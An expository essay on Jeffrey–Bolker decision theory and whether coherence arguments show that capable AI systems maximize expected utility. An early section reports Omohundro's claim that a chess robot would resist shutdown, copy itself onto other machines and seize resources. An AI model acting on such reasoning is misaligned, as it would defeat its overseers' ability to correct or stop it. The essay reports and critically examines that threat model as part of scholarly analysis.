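# Preferences over propositions and the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility

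## The claim, and what preferences can be about

Expected utility theory is the standard formal account of choice under uncertainty. Someone who follows it gives each possible result of an option a number for how good it would be, multiplies that number by the result's probability, adds up the products, and picks the option with the highest total. Economists model consumers and investors this way, and many philosophers think rationality requires it. Since 2007, some writers on artificial intelligence have also used the theory to predict how AI systems will behave. They argue that any sufficiently capable system will behave like an expected utility maximizer, whatever it was built from, because otherwise it would be liable to give up things it values and get nothing in return.

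Most versions of this argument start from a fixed list of final outcomes. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed in the 1960s that decision theory doesn't need one. In their version, an agent prefers one proposition to another, where a proposition is anything that can be true or false, such as "the shipment arrives late". The forecast about AI looks different under this version, and it is not obvious whether it is weaker or stronger.

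### The argument in four steps

1. If no expected-utility calculation fits an agent's preferences, the agent is open to sure losses: some series of trades (a money pump) or set of bets (a Dutch book), each acceptable to the agent, leaves it worse off by its own lights whatever happens.
2. Capable agents avoid sure losses.
3. So capable agents behave as if they maximize expected utility.
4. So capable agents are goal-directed. They tend to bring about some state of the world across varied circumstances, in a sense that not all behavior satisfies.

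Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, carefully states the first three steps. He replaces the fourth with a more modest premise, that knowing a system maximizes expected utility would help people predict what it will do. He rejects the argument as it stands, though he thinks weaker related arguments survive.

Bales traces the argument to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who presented an early version at the Singularity Summit in 2007. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2007) claimed that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics, and that such systems show four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition and creativity. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) added that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification.

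His best-known illustration is a chess-playing robot. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a ten-minute talk from the year before, Omohundro (2009) predicted that such a robot would resist shutdown unless its designers were very careful. It would do so even if nobody programmed it to want to survive, because it can't play chess while it is off, which makes shutdown about the worst outcome by its own scoring. For similar reasons, it would copy itself onto other machines and take resources, since space, time, matter and energy help with almost any goal, including chess.

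For the second step, Omohundro compared self-modification with markets and natural selection. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a competitor is currently exploiting, whereas a system that inspects and rewrites its own code has a reason to look for every weakness it might have and fix those that are worth the effort to remove. His version barely needs the fourth step, because he defines an intelligent system as one that acts to accomplish some goal. He therefore assumes the goal from the start and uses the expected utility theorem only to make its pursuit consistent, which is a weaker project than trying to derive goals from the theorem.

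Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote the version of the argument that most people in AI safety know. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), he works through examples in which someone with inconsistent preferences over pizza, fruit or gambles ends up with less than they could have had. He concedes in a footnote that none of the examples is a proof, and calls them intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist. He offers expected utility only as an "interim answer" to what an advanced machine intelligence might look like, at least approximately, to humans who could not see it running in circles.

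He wrote the essay for Arbital, a site of explanatory articles, where a companion page takes up the second step. That page, *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, argues that an AI need not understand any theory of rationality for the pressure to work. It is enough that the system, its programmers or its training process detects particular losses and corrects them. Full consistency would take too much computation for any real machine, so the page makes a considerably weaker claim than the usual version of step three: humans will not be able to predict any specific large inconsistency in such a system, because the system can easily fix any that they can easily foresee.

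On step four, AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) accepts that there is some pressure toward consistency, and probably also toward goal-directedness, but denies that consistency logically requires goal-directedness.

### Preference, utility and "representable as"

A ≻ B means that an agent strictly prefers A to B, and A ≽ B means that it likes A at least as much as B. The agent is indifferent between them if both A ≽ B and B ≽ A hold. Bales interprets these relations in terms of behavior, so an agent with A ≻ B is disposed to choose A when it can have either.

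*Completeness* is the condition that for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A person can violate it by being unable to rank two careers while also not regarding them as exactly tied. *Transitivity* is the condition that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) illustrates what can go wrong without transitivity, using a story about a new professor and a dean with three contracts. The professor prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B. He holds contract A, and pays the dean $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can offer him C again.

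Two further conditions concern chance. *Independence* requires that if A ≻ B, then a gamble that yields A with some probability and C otherwise is better than the same gamble with B in place of A. *Continuity* requires that if A ≻ B ≻ C, then some gamble between A and C is better than getting B for certain, and another is worse.

"Expected" here means a probability-weighted average. In Bales's example, a fair coin pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails, so the bet has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. People care about more than money, so the theory replaces pounds with utilities, which are numbers for how much the agent wants each result. In the 1940s von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over gambles meet the four conditions exactly when there is a utility function u such that the agent likes A at least as much as B if and only if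 the expected value of u is at least as high for A as for B. This kind of result is called a representation theorem. It does not show that violating the conditions leads to losses, so step one has to show that separately for each condition. Gustafsson devotes a book to this and claims compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close to one for continuity. Critics dispute the money pump for completeness. Gustafsson is also writing about what rationality requires, which Bales points out is a different question from what capable machines will do.

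"Representable as maximizing expected utility" therefore means that some suitable set of numbers exists, not that the agent contains those numbers or calculates with them. Yudkowsky illustrates the difference with a hospital administrator called Robert, who has $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as he can. Robert finds it obscene to put a price on a life and never does. Still, if he funds everything that costs less than $500,000 per life saved and nothing that costs more, his spending looks just like that of someone who prices a life at $500,000. If no single price fits his choices, he could save more people by reallocating the same money (leaving aside projects too big for the remaining budget). The price need not be unique. If nothing on his list costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, then $510,000 and $590,000 fit equally well. Utilities aren't unique either, since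 doubling them all or adding a million to each leaves the agent's choices the same.

### One umbrella, three theories

This leaves open what A and B are. Theorists have given at least three answers, and an ordinary decision shows how they differ. Bales imagines leaving an umbrella at home, with a 0.8 chance of getting wet and a 0.2 chance of staying dry. For illustration, suppose a dry walk with free hands has utility 10, a dry walk carrying an umbrella has utility 6, and getting wet has utility 0.

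For von Neumann and Morgenstern, preferences hold between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. Leaving the umbrella is a lottery with a 0.2 chance of a dry walk with free hands and a 0.8 chance of getting wet, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking the umbrella is a lottery with one possible result, worth 6. Neither lottery's description includes rain. The theory takes the probabilities as given, as with dice, and two acts that offer the same chances of the same outcomes count as one option.

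The statistician Leonard Savage wanted a theory for cases where nobody hands the agent any odds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) he started from a set of states of the world and a set of outcomes, and let preferences hold between acts, an act being a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. Leaving the umbrella assigns "wet" to rain and "dry with free hands" to no rain. The 0.8 is now the walker's own degree of belief in rain, and an observer can recover it from her choices: if she would rather win a prize in the event of rain than in the event that a coin lands heads, she treats rain as likelier than heads. Bales writes the general formula as

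EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) · U(s_a), summed over all states s,

where Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in state s, and s_a is the outcome of doing a in that state. The totals are 2 and 6 again. But Savage's agent has to rank *every* assignment of outcomes to states. One of these gets her soaked in dry weather and keeps her dry, with free hands, in a downpour. Nobody can perform that act, and she needs a preference about it anyway.

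Jeffrey dropped the division into states, acts and outcomes. "I leave the umbrella at home", "it rains" and "I get wet" are all propositions, and the walker can prefer any of them to any other, including ones she has no power over. The number attached to a proposition X is its desirability, V(X), which measures how good the news would be that X is true. The desirability of leaving the umbrella averages over the ways in which that could turn out to be true:

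V(leave) = P(rain | leave) · V(leave and rain) + P(no rain | leave) · V(leave and no rain) = 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.

The weights are probabilities of the weather *given* that she leaves the umbrella. These equal the unconditional probabilities if leaving it is no evidence about the weather. When an act is evidence for a state it does not cause, the choice of weights matters a lot, and decision theorists have argued about it for decades. Bales sets that dispute aside as largely independent of the argument about AI. Jeffrey and Bolker also found conditions under which a ranking of propositions yields probabilities and desirabilities together.

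So she should take the umbrella on all three accounts, but they differ on what "wet" can stand for. Suppose she has a phone in her pocket. If she leaves the umbrella and it rains, there is a 0.25 chance that the phone dies, for a total value of −6, and a 0.75 chance that it survives, for a total of 2. Jeffrey's theory needs no change, because the desirability of "leave and rain" was already the weighted average of these values: 0.25 × (−6) + 0.75 × 2 = 0. The −6 may itself be an average over further possibilities, such as whether the phone is insured. For von Neumann and Morgenstern, and for Savage, it was a mistake to list "wet" as an outcome. The list should have had two outcomes in its place, one in which she gets wet and the phone dies and one in which she gets wet and it survives.

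### What a final outcome has to contain

Gustafsson defines a final outcome as "a description of the world that captures everything that the agent cares about". "Wet with a working phone" is not a final outcome if the walker also cares whether she catches a cold, or whether she has broken a promise to her mother to take the umbrella. If she cares about what happens next year, or about strangers, the description must include those too. For an agent with wide enough concerns, a final outcome is close to a complete history of the world.

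The example of the dean's contracts depends on this too. The professor has a sure loss only if having contract A at the end is the same as having it at the beginning in every respect he cares about except the $60. A professor who enjoys haggling doesn't meet this condition, because he also gets that enjoyment. Gustafsson builds the condition into the set-up by having the agent finish with something just like the original but certainly worse in one respect that matters to it.

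Yudkowsky runs into the same difficulty with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Offered a certain $1 million or a 90% chance of $5 million, most people take the certain million. Other subjects, offered a 50% chance of $1 million or a 45% chance of $5 million, mostly take the 45% chance. The second choice is the first one made conditional on a coin flip, so anyone with both preferences violates independence, and no utilities for the sums of money fit both. Yudkowsky shows how to take two cents from such a person, one for switching gambles before the coin lands and one for switching back afterwards. He allows that the person may value the feeling of certainty itself, but holds that this does not fit the expected utility formalism.

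If a person cares whether the money was certain, Gustafsson's definition requires the outcome to include that fact, so the outcome becomes something like "a million dollars that was never in doubt". Von Neumann and Morgenstern require preferences over every lottery on the listed outcomes, so the agent must also rank a 50% chance of a million dollars that was never in doubt, even though that lottery is contradictory. Jeffrey's agent doesn't have to rank it, because Jeffrey leaves impossible propositions out of the ranking.

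The list also makes the argument somewhat circular. A theorist must already know everything the agent cares about to write the list, but the theorem was supposed to derive the agent's values from its preferences over lotteries built from that same list. A textbook author can stipulate the entries, but it is much less clear who could do so for an AI system produced by training.

In the setting Bolker axiomatized, the list cannot be completed even in principle. Every possible proposition splits into more specific ones, as "wet" split over the phone, and none of them describes a complete world. An agent can still rank propositions, and desirabilities can fit its ranking. But in its usual form, step three is the claim that capable agents maximize expected utility over outcomes, and the sum in Bales's formula requires an outcome s_a for every state. If no set of outcomes is available in advance,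 it is unclear what it means to claim that an agent maximizes expected utility over them.

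## The representation theorem for preferences over propositions

An agent without a list of outcomes can still maximize desirability. Jeffrey published the rule for desirability in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his dissertation, Bolker proved the theorems that connect this rule to preferences. He published them in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (1966) and presented them to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (1967). In *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker recalls that he had originally hoped to prove theorems about a mathematical structure from quantum mechanics, but never came close.

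### The desirability rule

If A and B are incompatible, then

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

This generalizes the averaging in the umbrella example. The fraction P(A) / [P(A) + P(B)] is the probability of A given that A or B is true, so the average weights each proposition by how likely it is to be the true one.

Suppose a merchant is waiting for a shipment. She gives probability 1/4 to each of four possibilities. Their desirabilities are 3 for "on time and intact", 1 for "on time but damaged", −1 for "late but intact" and −3 for "late and damaged". Then

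V(on time) = (1/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1) / (1/4 + 1/4) = 2,

and by the same calculation V(late) = −2. "On time or late" covers all four possibilities and has desirability 0. It is a tautology, so it tells her nothing. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, puts the zero of the scale there, which makes positive numbers good news and negative numbers bad news.

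Desirabilities change when beliefs change, even if the agent still cares about the same things, as Schwarz points out in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. If the merchant comes to think an on-time shipment is three times as likely to be intact as damaged, V(on time) rises from 2 to 2.5.

She could also split "on time" another way, such as by whether the goods came by road or rail, and the rule would give the same number. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this partition invariance and thinks any reasonable decision theory needs it. Savage's formula lacks this property because it is sure to be right only for final outcomes.

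Joyce takes A ≽ B to mean that the agent would rather learn that A is true than that B is, whereas Bales takes preference to be a disposition to choose. These readings can rank A and B differently even when the agent can choose between them. Broome's example is a prisoners' dilemma against a twin. If both players act nice, they get 5 each, and if both act nasty, they get 1 each. If only one acts nasty, that player gets 7 and the other gets 0. The twins think very much alike, so learning that she was going to act nice would be good news for either of them, because her twin would probably do the same. But acting nasty gets her more whatever her twin does, and most people think it is the rational choice for someone who cares only about her own payoff. Broome concludes that such cases may count against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but not as a theory of how good things are. In the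 argument about AI, a representation of which news a system would prefer is therefore not enough to predict what the system will do.

### What the conditions require

Bolker's theorem puts four conditions on the agent's preferences and several more on the collection of propositions it ranks.

*Ordering* requires preferences to be complete and transitive over all the propositions in the collection. The merchant has to rank "the shipment is late" against "my brother moves to Lisbon", and against any non-contradictory logical combination of the two.

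*Averaging* requires that if A and B are incompatible and A ≻ B, then "A or B" ranks strictly between them. If the agent is instead indifferent between these incompatible propositions, she must be indifferent among A, B and "A or B". *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong that recommends Jeffrey and Bolker's framework for modeling agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. This person should rank "I visit one or the other" in between.

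Averaging resembles independence but is much weaker. Independence applies to mixtures of two prospects with any probabilities, whereas averaging applies to "A or B", where the two propositions keep the probabilities the agent already gives them. Broome considers it an advantage that the theory doesn't need independence, which critics have attacked for decades.

*Impartiality* applies when A, B and C are pairwise incompatible and the agent is indifferent between A and B, not indifferent between A and C, and indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". It requires the agent to be indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D incompatible with A and B.

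*Continuity* concerns infinite sequences of propositions. Suppose each proposition implies the next, and let A be the proposition that at least one of them is true. If A ranks strictly between B and C, then from some point on every proposition in the sequence must also rank strictly between them. A matching requirement applies to sequences whose propositions become more specific.

The propositions must form a Boolean algebra that is atomless and complete. "Complete" here means that the algebra contains the disjunction of any set of mutually incompatible members, even an infinite set, which is different from completeness of preferences. The agent ranks everything in the algebra except the impossible proposition.

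A spinning pointer gives a rough picture of such an algebra. Each proposition places the pointer's stopping point in some region of the dial, and any region can be cut into smaller ones. "The pointer stops at exactly 90 degrees" is not in the algebra, because it has probability zero and averaging rules out such propositions. If P(B) were zero and A ≻ B, the desirability rule would make V(A or B) equal to V(A), whereas averaging requires it to be lower. According to Broome, Bolker's defense is that a theorist can leave out whatever the agent gives probability zero. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that probability zero doesn't mean impossible, because a physical constant might have some exact value even though each exact value has probability zero. Leaving those propositions out is harmless only if the agent never needs to consider them one at a time.

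Transitivity and averaging are plausible demands of reason, but atomlessness and completeness of the algebra are not, since nobody is irrational for failing to distinguish infinitely many grades of lateness. These conditions give the proof enough propositions to work with, and continuity mostly serves the same purpose. Completeness of preferences is harder to classify, since some people think a rational agent can have gaps in its ranking. Joyce suggests a weaker reading of similar axioms about belief, on which an agent's actual opinions only have to be *extendible* to a full set that satisfies the axioms. An AI system with finite memory would need a similar reading for preferences, because it can't rank infinitely many propositions individually. But a partial ranking can usually be extended in more than one way, so the probabilities and desirabilities would depend partly on which extension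 the theorist picked.

### How preferences reveal equal probability

Impartiality provides a way to tell when the agent thinks two propositions are equally likely. The theorem needs this because it derives probabilities from preferences alone.

Suppose A and B both have desirability 6, and C, which is incompatible with both, has desirability 0 and probability 0.2. If A has probability 0.3, then V(A or C) = (0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.5 = 3.6. If B has probability 0.1, then V(B or C) = (0.1 × 6 + 0.2 × 0) / 0.3 = 2. The first value is closer to 6 because A is more probable than B. The agent will be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C" only if A and B are equally probable, so an observer can check whether they are without asking the agent about probability.

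The same test also gives fractions of a proposition's probability. If a proposition splits into ten incompatible parts, all equally desirable, and every pair passes the test, then each part has a tenth of the probability of the whole. In an atomless algebra, any possible proposition can always be split further.

Impartiality requires that the choice of C make no difference. Without it, an agent could be indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C", which suggests that A and B are equally probable, but prefer "A or D" to "B or D", which suggests that they aren't. Averaging doesn't rule this out, since each of the four disjunctions can still rank between its two parts. Bolker shows that averaging and continuity alone give a looser representation, in which, roughly, a proposition's weight can vary with the level of desirability at which the agent is comparing things. With impartiality, the same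 P and V work at every level.

Savage needed a similar assumption for his own test, which compares winning a prize if it rains with winning it if a coin lands heads. One of his postulates is that the result doesn't depend on the prizes used.

It is harder to say why a rational agent must be impartial. Broome admits that his explanation is unsatisfactory, because the test makes sense only if desirabilities already average by probability, which is what the theorem is supposed to establish. He adds that Savage's postulate has exactly the same problem. In notes for a talk, Bolker (1998), in *The Logic of Decision*, compares impartiality to Euclid's parallel postulate and calls it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This makes it somewhat less impressive that the theory does without independence. Averaging is a weak assumption, but impartiality restores much of the strength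 lost by dropping independence, and it has less intuitive appeal than either.

### Bolker's theorem and its weak uniqueness

If an agent's preferences satisfy all these conditions, there are a probability measure P and a desirability function V that obey the desirability rule, such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when V(A) ≥ V(B).

The proof works with the product of probability and desirability, N(A) = P(A)V(A), instead of with V directly. Like probability, N is additive, so N(A or B) = N(A) + N(B) when A and B are incompatible. Desirability is N divided by P, so the desirability rule follows immediately.

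However, the agent's preferences don't pick out one such pair. As Broome states Bolker's uniqueness theorem, another pair P′ and V′ represents the same preferences exactly when there are numbers a, b, c and d such that

P′ = P(cV + d) and V′ = (aV + b) / (cV + d),

where ad − bc is positive, cV + d is positive for every proposition in the ranking, and cV + d = 1 at the tautology. The last condition keeps the total probability at 1.

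If c = 0, then d = 1 and the formulas reduce to P′ = P and V′ = aV + b, which is the ordinary freedom to rescale utilities. If c is not 0, the probabilities change as well. Joyce stresses that this extra freedom remains even after a theorist has fixed a zero and a unit for desirability.

We can see where the freedom comes from by drawing each proposition A as an arrow from the origin that goes P(A) to the right and N(A) up or down. Its slope is V(A). The arrow for "A or B" is the sum of the arrows for A and B, so it points in a direction between them, as averaging requires. Preferences depend only on the order of the slopes, so tilting or stretching the whole picture changes no preference as long as the arrows keep their order and all still point to the right. *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*, another LessWrong post, describes these changes as rotations of vectors.

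Some authors state the uniqueness result too strongly. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to model agents who refine their own values. In a footnote, they say that the representation is unique up to a positive affine transformation of utility (V′ = aV + b, with a positive) and a compensating rescaling of probability by a positive constant. This leaves out every case in which c is not 0. Also, the rescaling constant can only be 1, since probabilities must sum to 1.

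### One ranking, two sets of beliefs

For the merchant, let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 1. Then ad − bc = 1. The tautology has V = 0, so cV + d = 1 for the tautology. The value of cV + d ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, so it is always positive.

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time and intact | 0.25 | 3 | 0.325 | 2.31 |
| On time but damaged | 0.25 | 1 | 0.275 | 0.91 |
| Late but intact | 0.25 | −1 | 0.225 | −1.11 |
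| Late and damaged | 0.25 | −3 | 0.175 | −4.29 |

On the second description, she thinks the shipment has a 60% chance of being on time, instead of 50%. She also thinks "late and damaged" is less likely, but worse, than on the first description. Multiplying probability by desirability gives 0.75, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.75 on both descriptions.

The four possibilities combine into fifteen propositions, not counting the impossible one. Writing w, x, y and z for the four rows in order, all fifteen keep their places:

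| Propositions at this rank | V | V′ |
|---|---|---|
| w | 3 | 2.31 |
| w or x (on time) | 2 | 1.67 |
| x; w or y (intact); w or x or y | 1 | 0.91 |
| w or x or z | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| w or z; x or y; the tautology | 0 | 0 |
| w or y or z | −0.33 | −0.34 |
| y; x or z (damaged); x or y or z | −1 | −1.11 |
| y or z (late) | −2 | −2.50 |
| z | −3 | −4.29 |

For "on time", the second description gives (0.75 + 0.25) / (0.325 + 0.275) = 1.67, which matches the formula V / (0.1V + 1) at V = 2. The formula also converts the old desirability of any disjunction into its new one, because P′ and P′V′ both add up over incompatible propositions. Since the slope of (aV + b) / (cV + d) is (ad − bc) / (cV + d)², which is positive, the new desirability rises whenever V rises. So the ranking can't change, however finely the merchant divides the possibilities.

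A value of 0.1 for c is fairly mild. If no proposition in her ranking, however specific, has a desirability above 3 or below −3, c can be anything between −1/3 and 1/3. At c = 0.3 she is 80% confident that the shipment will be on time. At c = −0.3 she is 20% confident, and "on time and intact" has a probability of only 0.025 but a desirability of 30. All of these descriptions fit her preferences between propositions in the algebra equally well.

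Some of her beliefs do stay fixed. If a proposition is as desirable as the tautology, cV + d = 1 and its probability doesn't change. "On time and intact, or late and damaged" has probability 0.5 on every description, and so does heads on a coin toss that she doesn't care about. Equally desirable propositions also keep their relative probabilities, since each probability is multiplied by the same number. This fits the impartiality test, which compares only equally desirable propositions. The comparisons that can vary are between the probabilities of propositions that differ in desirability.

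### Why unbounded desirabilities remove the slack

The condition that cV + d be positive everywhere limits c. With the zero of V at the tautology, d = 1, so cV must stay above −1. If some proposition has desirability −100, a positive c must be less than 1/100. If some proposition has desirability 100, a negative c must be greater than −1/100. If desirabilities are unbounded both above and below, c must be 0, so P is unique and V is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. In the picture of arrows, the slopes come arbitrarily close to vertical at both ends, so any tilt would push some arrow past vertical.

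This requires desirabilities to be unbounded in both directions. If they are unbounded above but never fall below −3, then c = 0.1 is allowed, and V / (0.1V + 1) never reaches 10. The same preferences can therefore be represented by either bounded or unbounded desirabilities. Broome takes this to show that unboundedness need not mean extreme desirability.

Most other theories don't allow unbounded utilities, because of the St. Petersburg game. If there are prizes worth 2, 4, 8 and so on without limit, a theorist can define a gamble that gives them with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. Jeffrey's theory doesn't let a theorist assign probabilities to prizes in this way, so the gamble can't be defined. Joyce still thinks the paradox gives compelling reasons against having unbounded preferences, so he expects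 non-uniqueness to be the normal case. Broome points out that nobody has given an intuitive description of what makes preferences unbounded, which makes it hard to check whether any real agent, human or artificial, has the unbounded preferences that would remove the non-uniqueness.

### What happens to "the agent's utility function"

People who say that a capable AI system will have *a* utility function usually mean that the function is unique up to the choice of zero and unit. This holds in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory and in Savage's. In Jeffrey's theory, preferences generally don't fix beliefs and desires separately, so many different pairs of probability and utility functions fit the same preferences equally well.

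This affects claims about how much an agent wants something. On the merchant's first description, damage lowers desirability by 2 whether the shipment is on time or late. On the second, damage lowers it by 1.40 if the shipment is on time and 3.17 if it is late. So her preferences don't determine whether she minds damage more when the goods are already late.

Broome, following Bolker and Jeffrey, attributes the difference to the comparisons that other theories assume people can make. Suppose the merchant could rank a lottery in which a fair coin decides between "on time and intact" and "late and damaged". On the first description the lottery has utility (3 − 3) / 2 = 0, so she is indifferent between it and the tautology. On the second it has utility (2.31 − 4.29) / 2 = −0.99, so she prefers the tautology. One such preference would distinguish the two descriptions. But she doesn't believe a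 coin can determine when a ship arrives, and Jeffrey's theory doesn't require her to pretend that it can. She can rank the proposition "heads, on time and intact, or tails, late and damaged", but that isn't the lottery, because each half keeps the probability she gives it. This proposition has utility 0 on both descriptions.

The ambiguity has a limited effect on predictions, because all the descriptions agree on the ranking. They also keep agreeing when she learns something and updates in the standard way. If she learns C, her new preference between A and B is her old preference between "A and C" and "B and C". But the descriptions can predict different preferences if her probabilities change in some other way while her desires stay fixed. So if engineers could edit an AI system's beliefs directly, they couldn't work out its new preferences from its old ones alone.

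A reply in the comments on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* describes the non-uniqueness as a form of imprecision built into the framework. This form is unusual because each P comes with its own V, and all the pairs give the same ranking. In most models of imprecise belief, the agent has several probability functions and one utility function, so the best option can depend on which probability function is used.

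### Two ways to recover a single pair

Joyce thinks the trouble comes from trying to derive beliefs from preferences at all. He points out that when preferences are bounded, an agent can satisfy every condition on preference while holding beliefs that no probability function fits. The merchant could be more confident that the shipment will be on time and intact than that it will be late and damaged, and also more confident that it *won't* be on time and intact than that it won't be late and damaged. These beliefs are incoherent, but we can't detect that from her preferences, because they don't determine which of the two outcomes is more likely.

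Joyce rejects the view that a rational agent has only the beliefs that its preferences force on it, since it would mean that people with mild desires can't have opinions about the relative likelihood of very good and very bad things. He says that a Buddhist who had extinguished all desire could still think some events unlikely.

Joyce instead starts with two rankings, one of preference and one of confidence. The confidence ranking has to satisfy its own axioms, and two further conditions link it to the preferences. The more important of these generalizes the impartiality test. Suppose X is at least as desirable as Y, and Z is better than both. If "X or Z" nevertheless ranks below "Y or Z", then X must lower the average more than Y does because X is more probable, so the agent has to be more confident in X than in Y. A mirror-image condition covers the case where Z is worse than both. Joyce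 proves that a single probability function, paired with a utility function, then represents both rankings.

A single probability is enough to select one description, provided it is for a proposition that isn't exactly as desirable as the tautology. Suppose the merchant's confidence ranking gives "on time" probability 0.6, where the first description gave it probability 0.5 and desirability 2. Joyce's formula for the missing number is then c = (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.5 × 2) = 0.1, which selects the second description in full. But this evidence can't come from preferences over the same propositions. People can often report how confident they are, but an AI system would require a measure of its beliefs that doesn't depend on its preferences.

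Richard Bradley, a philosopher in Jeffrey's tradition, instead enlarges the set of propositions by adding conditionals such as "if it rains, I get wet". Huttegger and Rothfus (2021), in *Bradley Conditionals and Dynamic Choice*, report that the standard representation results still hold and that theories like Savage's plausibly fit inside Jeffrey's with this addition. The merchant can now compare "if the shipment is on time, I win a prize, and otherwise I don't" with "if the coin lands heads, I win a prize, and otherwise I don't". As long as the prize is worth the same to her in every case, her preference shows whether she thinks an on-time shipment is more likely than heads.

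Joyce objects to the assumption, in Bradley's 1999 version of the theorem, that for any propositions X and Y there is some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z". For the merchant, some circumstance would have to make an on-time, intact delivery as bad as a late, damaged one. A fire at her warehouse the same day might make it so. But the assumption also covers cases where Y already rules out most of what could go wrong, and a suitable Z is harder to find in those cases. Joyce has a similar complaint about Savage's theory and the others that deliver unique probabilities. They all need prospects that match exactly in desirability across very different events, and often there is no plausible way to find them.

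## Utility defined on events instead of worlds

The merchant ranked all fifteen of her propositions without describing a complete world. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a rational agent's values work like this in general. He considers his position conservative because it stays close to standard expected utility theory, though it rejects a common account of where the utilities come from.

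### What Demski rejects

He calls the picture *reductive utility* and breaks it into three assumptions:

1. A world is, more or less, a physical configuration of the universe, such as the position and momentum of every particle. An agent's beliefs are about which configuration is the real one.
2. The agent's utility function gives every world a number. An agent that knew the whole configuration could not still be unsure how good it was.
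3. This function is computable. Given a world, written as an endless string of 0s and 1s, and a margin of error, some program prints the world's utility to within that margin and then stops.

Demski admits that he may be attacking a straw man, since he has heard the full view only in conversation, but he thinks many people assume much of it.

On this view, the merchant's utility function would have to identify ships, crates and damage from a list of particle positions. If physicists then adopted a theory without particles, the function would no longer apply to any world she thought possible. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis.

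In Demski's alternative, an agent can have beliefs about anything it can think about, and tables and chairs are as basic as quarks. The agent assigns desirabilities directly to propositions about these things. Under reductive utility, worlds have utilities, and the agent calculates a proposition's expected utility by averaging over worlds. Demski instead treats every desirability as an estimate. The estimates must be consistent with each other under the desirability rule, but the agent doesn't derive them from a more basic set. He finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions".

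### The button

Requiring a utility function to be computable is more restrictive than it looks. A program that stops has read only finitely many digits of the world's description, so the digits it hasn't read can't make much difference to the utility. In Demski's counterexample, an agent may press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whatever the day, and never pressing it is worth −10.

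We can write each history as a string of digits, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button. A program can read the digits until it finds a 1 and then print 10. But if the agent never presses the button, the program finds only zeros, and it can't safely stop after a million of them because the next digit might be a 1. Any number it printed then would be wrong by at least 10 for some history that begins with those zeros. So no program computes this utility function, although the preference is easy to understand.

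The agent can still evaluate its situation each day. Suppose it initially gives probability 1/2 to never pressing and 2^−(n+1) to pressing on day n. The probabilities for pressing are 1/4 for day 1, 1/8 for day 2 and so on, and they add up to 1/2. After n days without a press, the initial probabilities of the remaining days total 2^−(n+1), compared with 1/2 for never pressing, so the agent's probability that it will ever press is 1/(1 + 2^n).

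| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Value of the agent's prospects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |

After two days, for example, the value is 1/5 × 10 + 4/5 × (−10) = −6. The agent can calculate each entry in a few steps, without reading an infinite history. "I press the button today" is worth 10 throughout, so the agent would press immediately, as Demski notes. The calculation requires the agent to have probabilities for its own future acts. Savage's theory doesn't provide them, because it keeps acts separate from the things an agent has beliefs about. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* counts this among the main reasons to prefer Jeffrey and Bolker's framework.

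The example gets harder if pressing becomes more valuable each day. Suppose pressing on day n is worth 10 − 1/n, so no day is best. Each morning, the agent might think that if it waits, it has a 50% chance of pressing tomorrow, a 25% chance of pressing the day after, and so on. Waiting then looks better than pressing, so the agent waits every day and never presses, which is the worst result on its own scale. Its probabilities are always consistent, but they assign zero to never pressing, which is what the agent does. In Bolker's algebra, "I never press" would be missing from the ranking.

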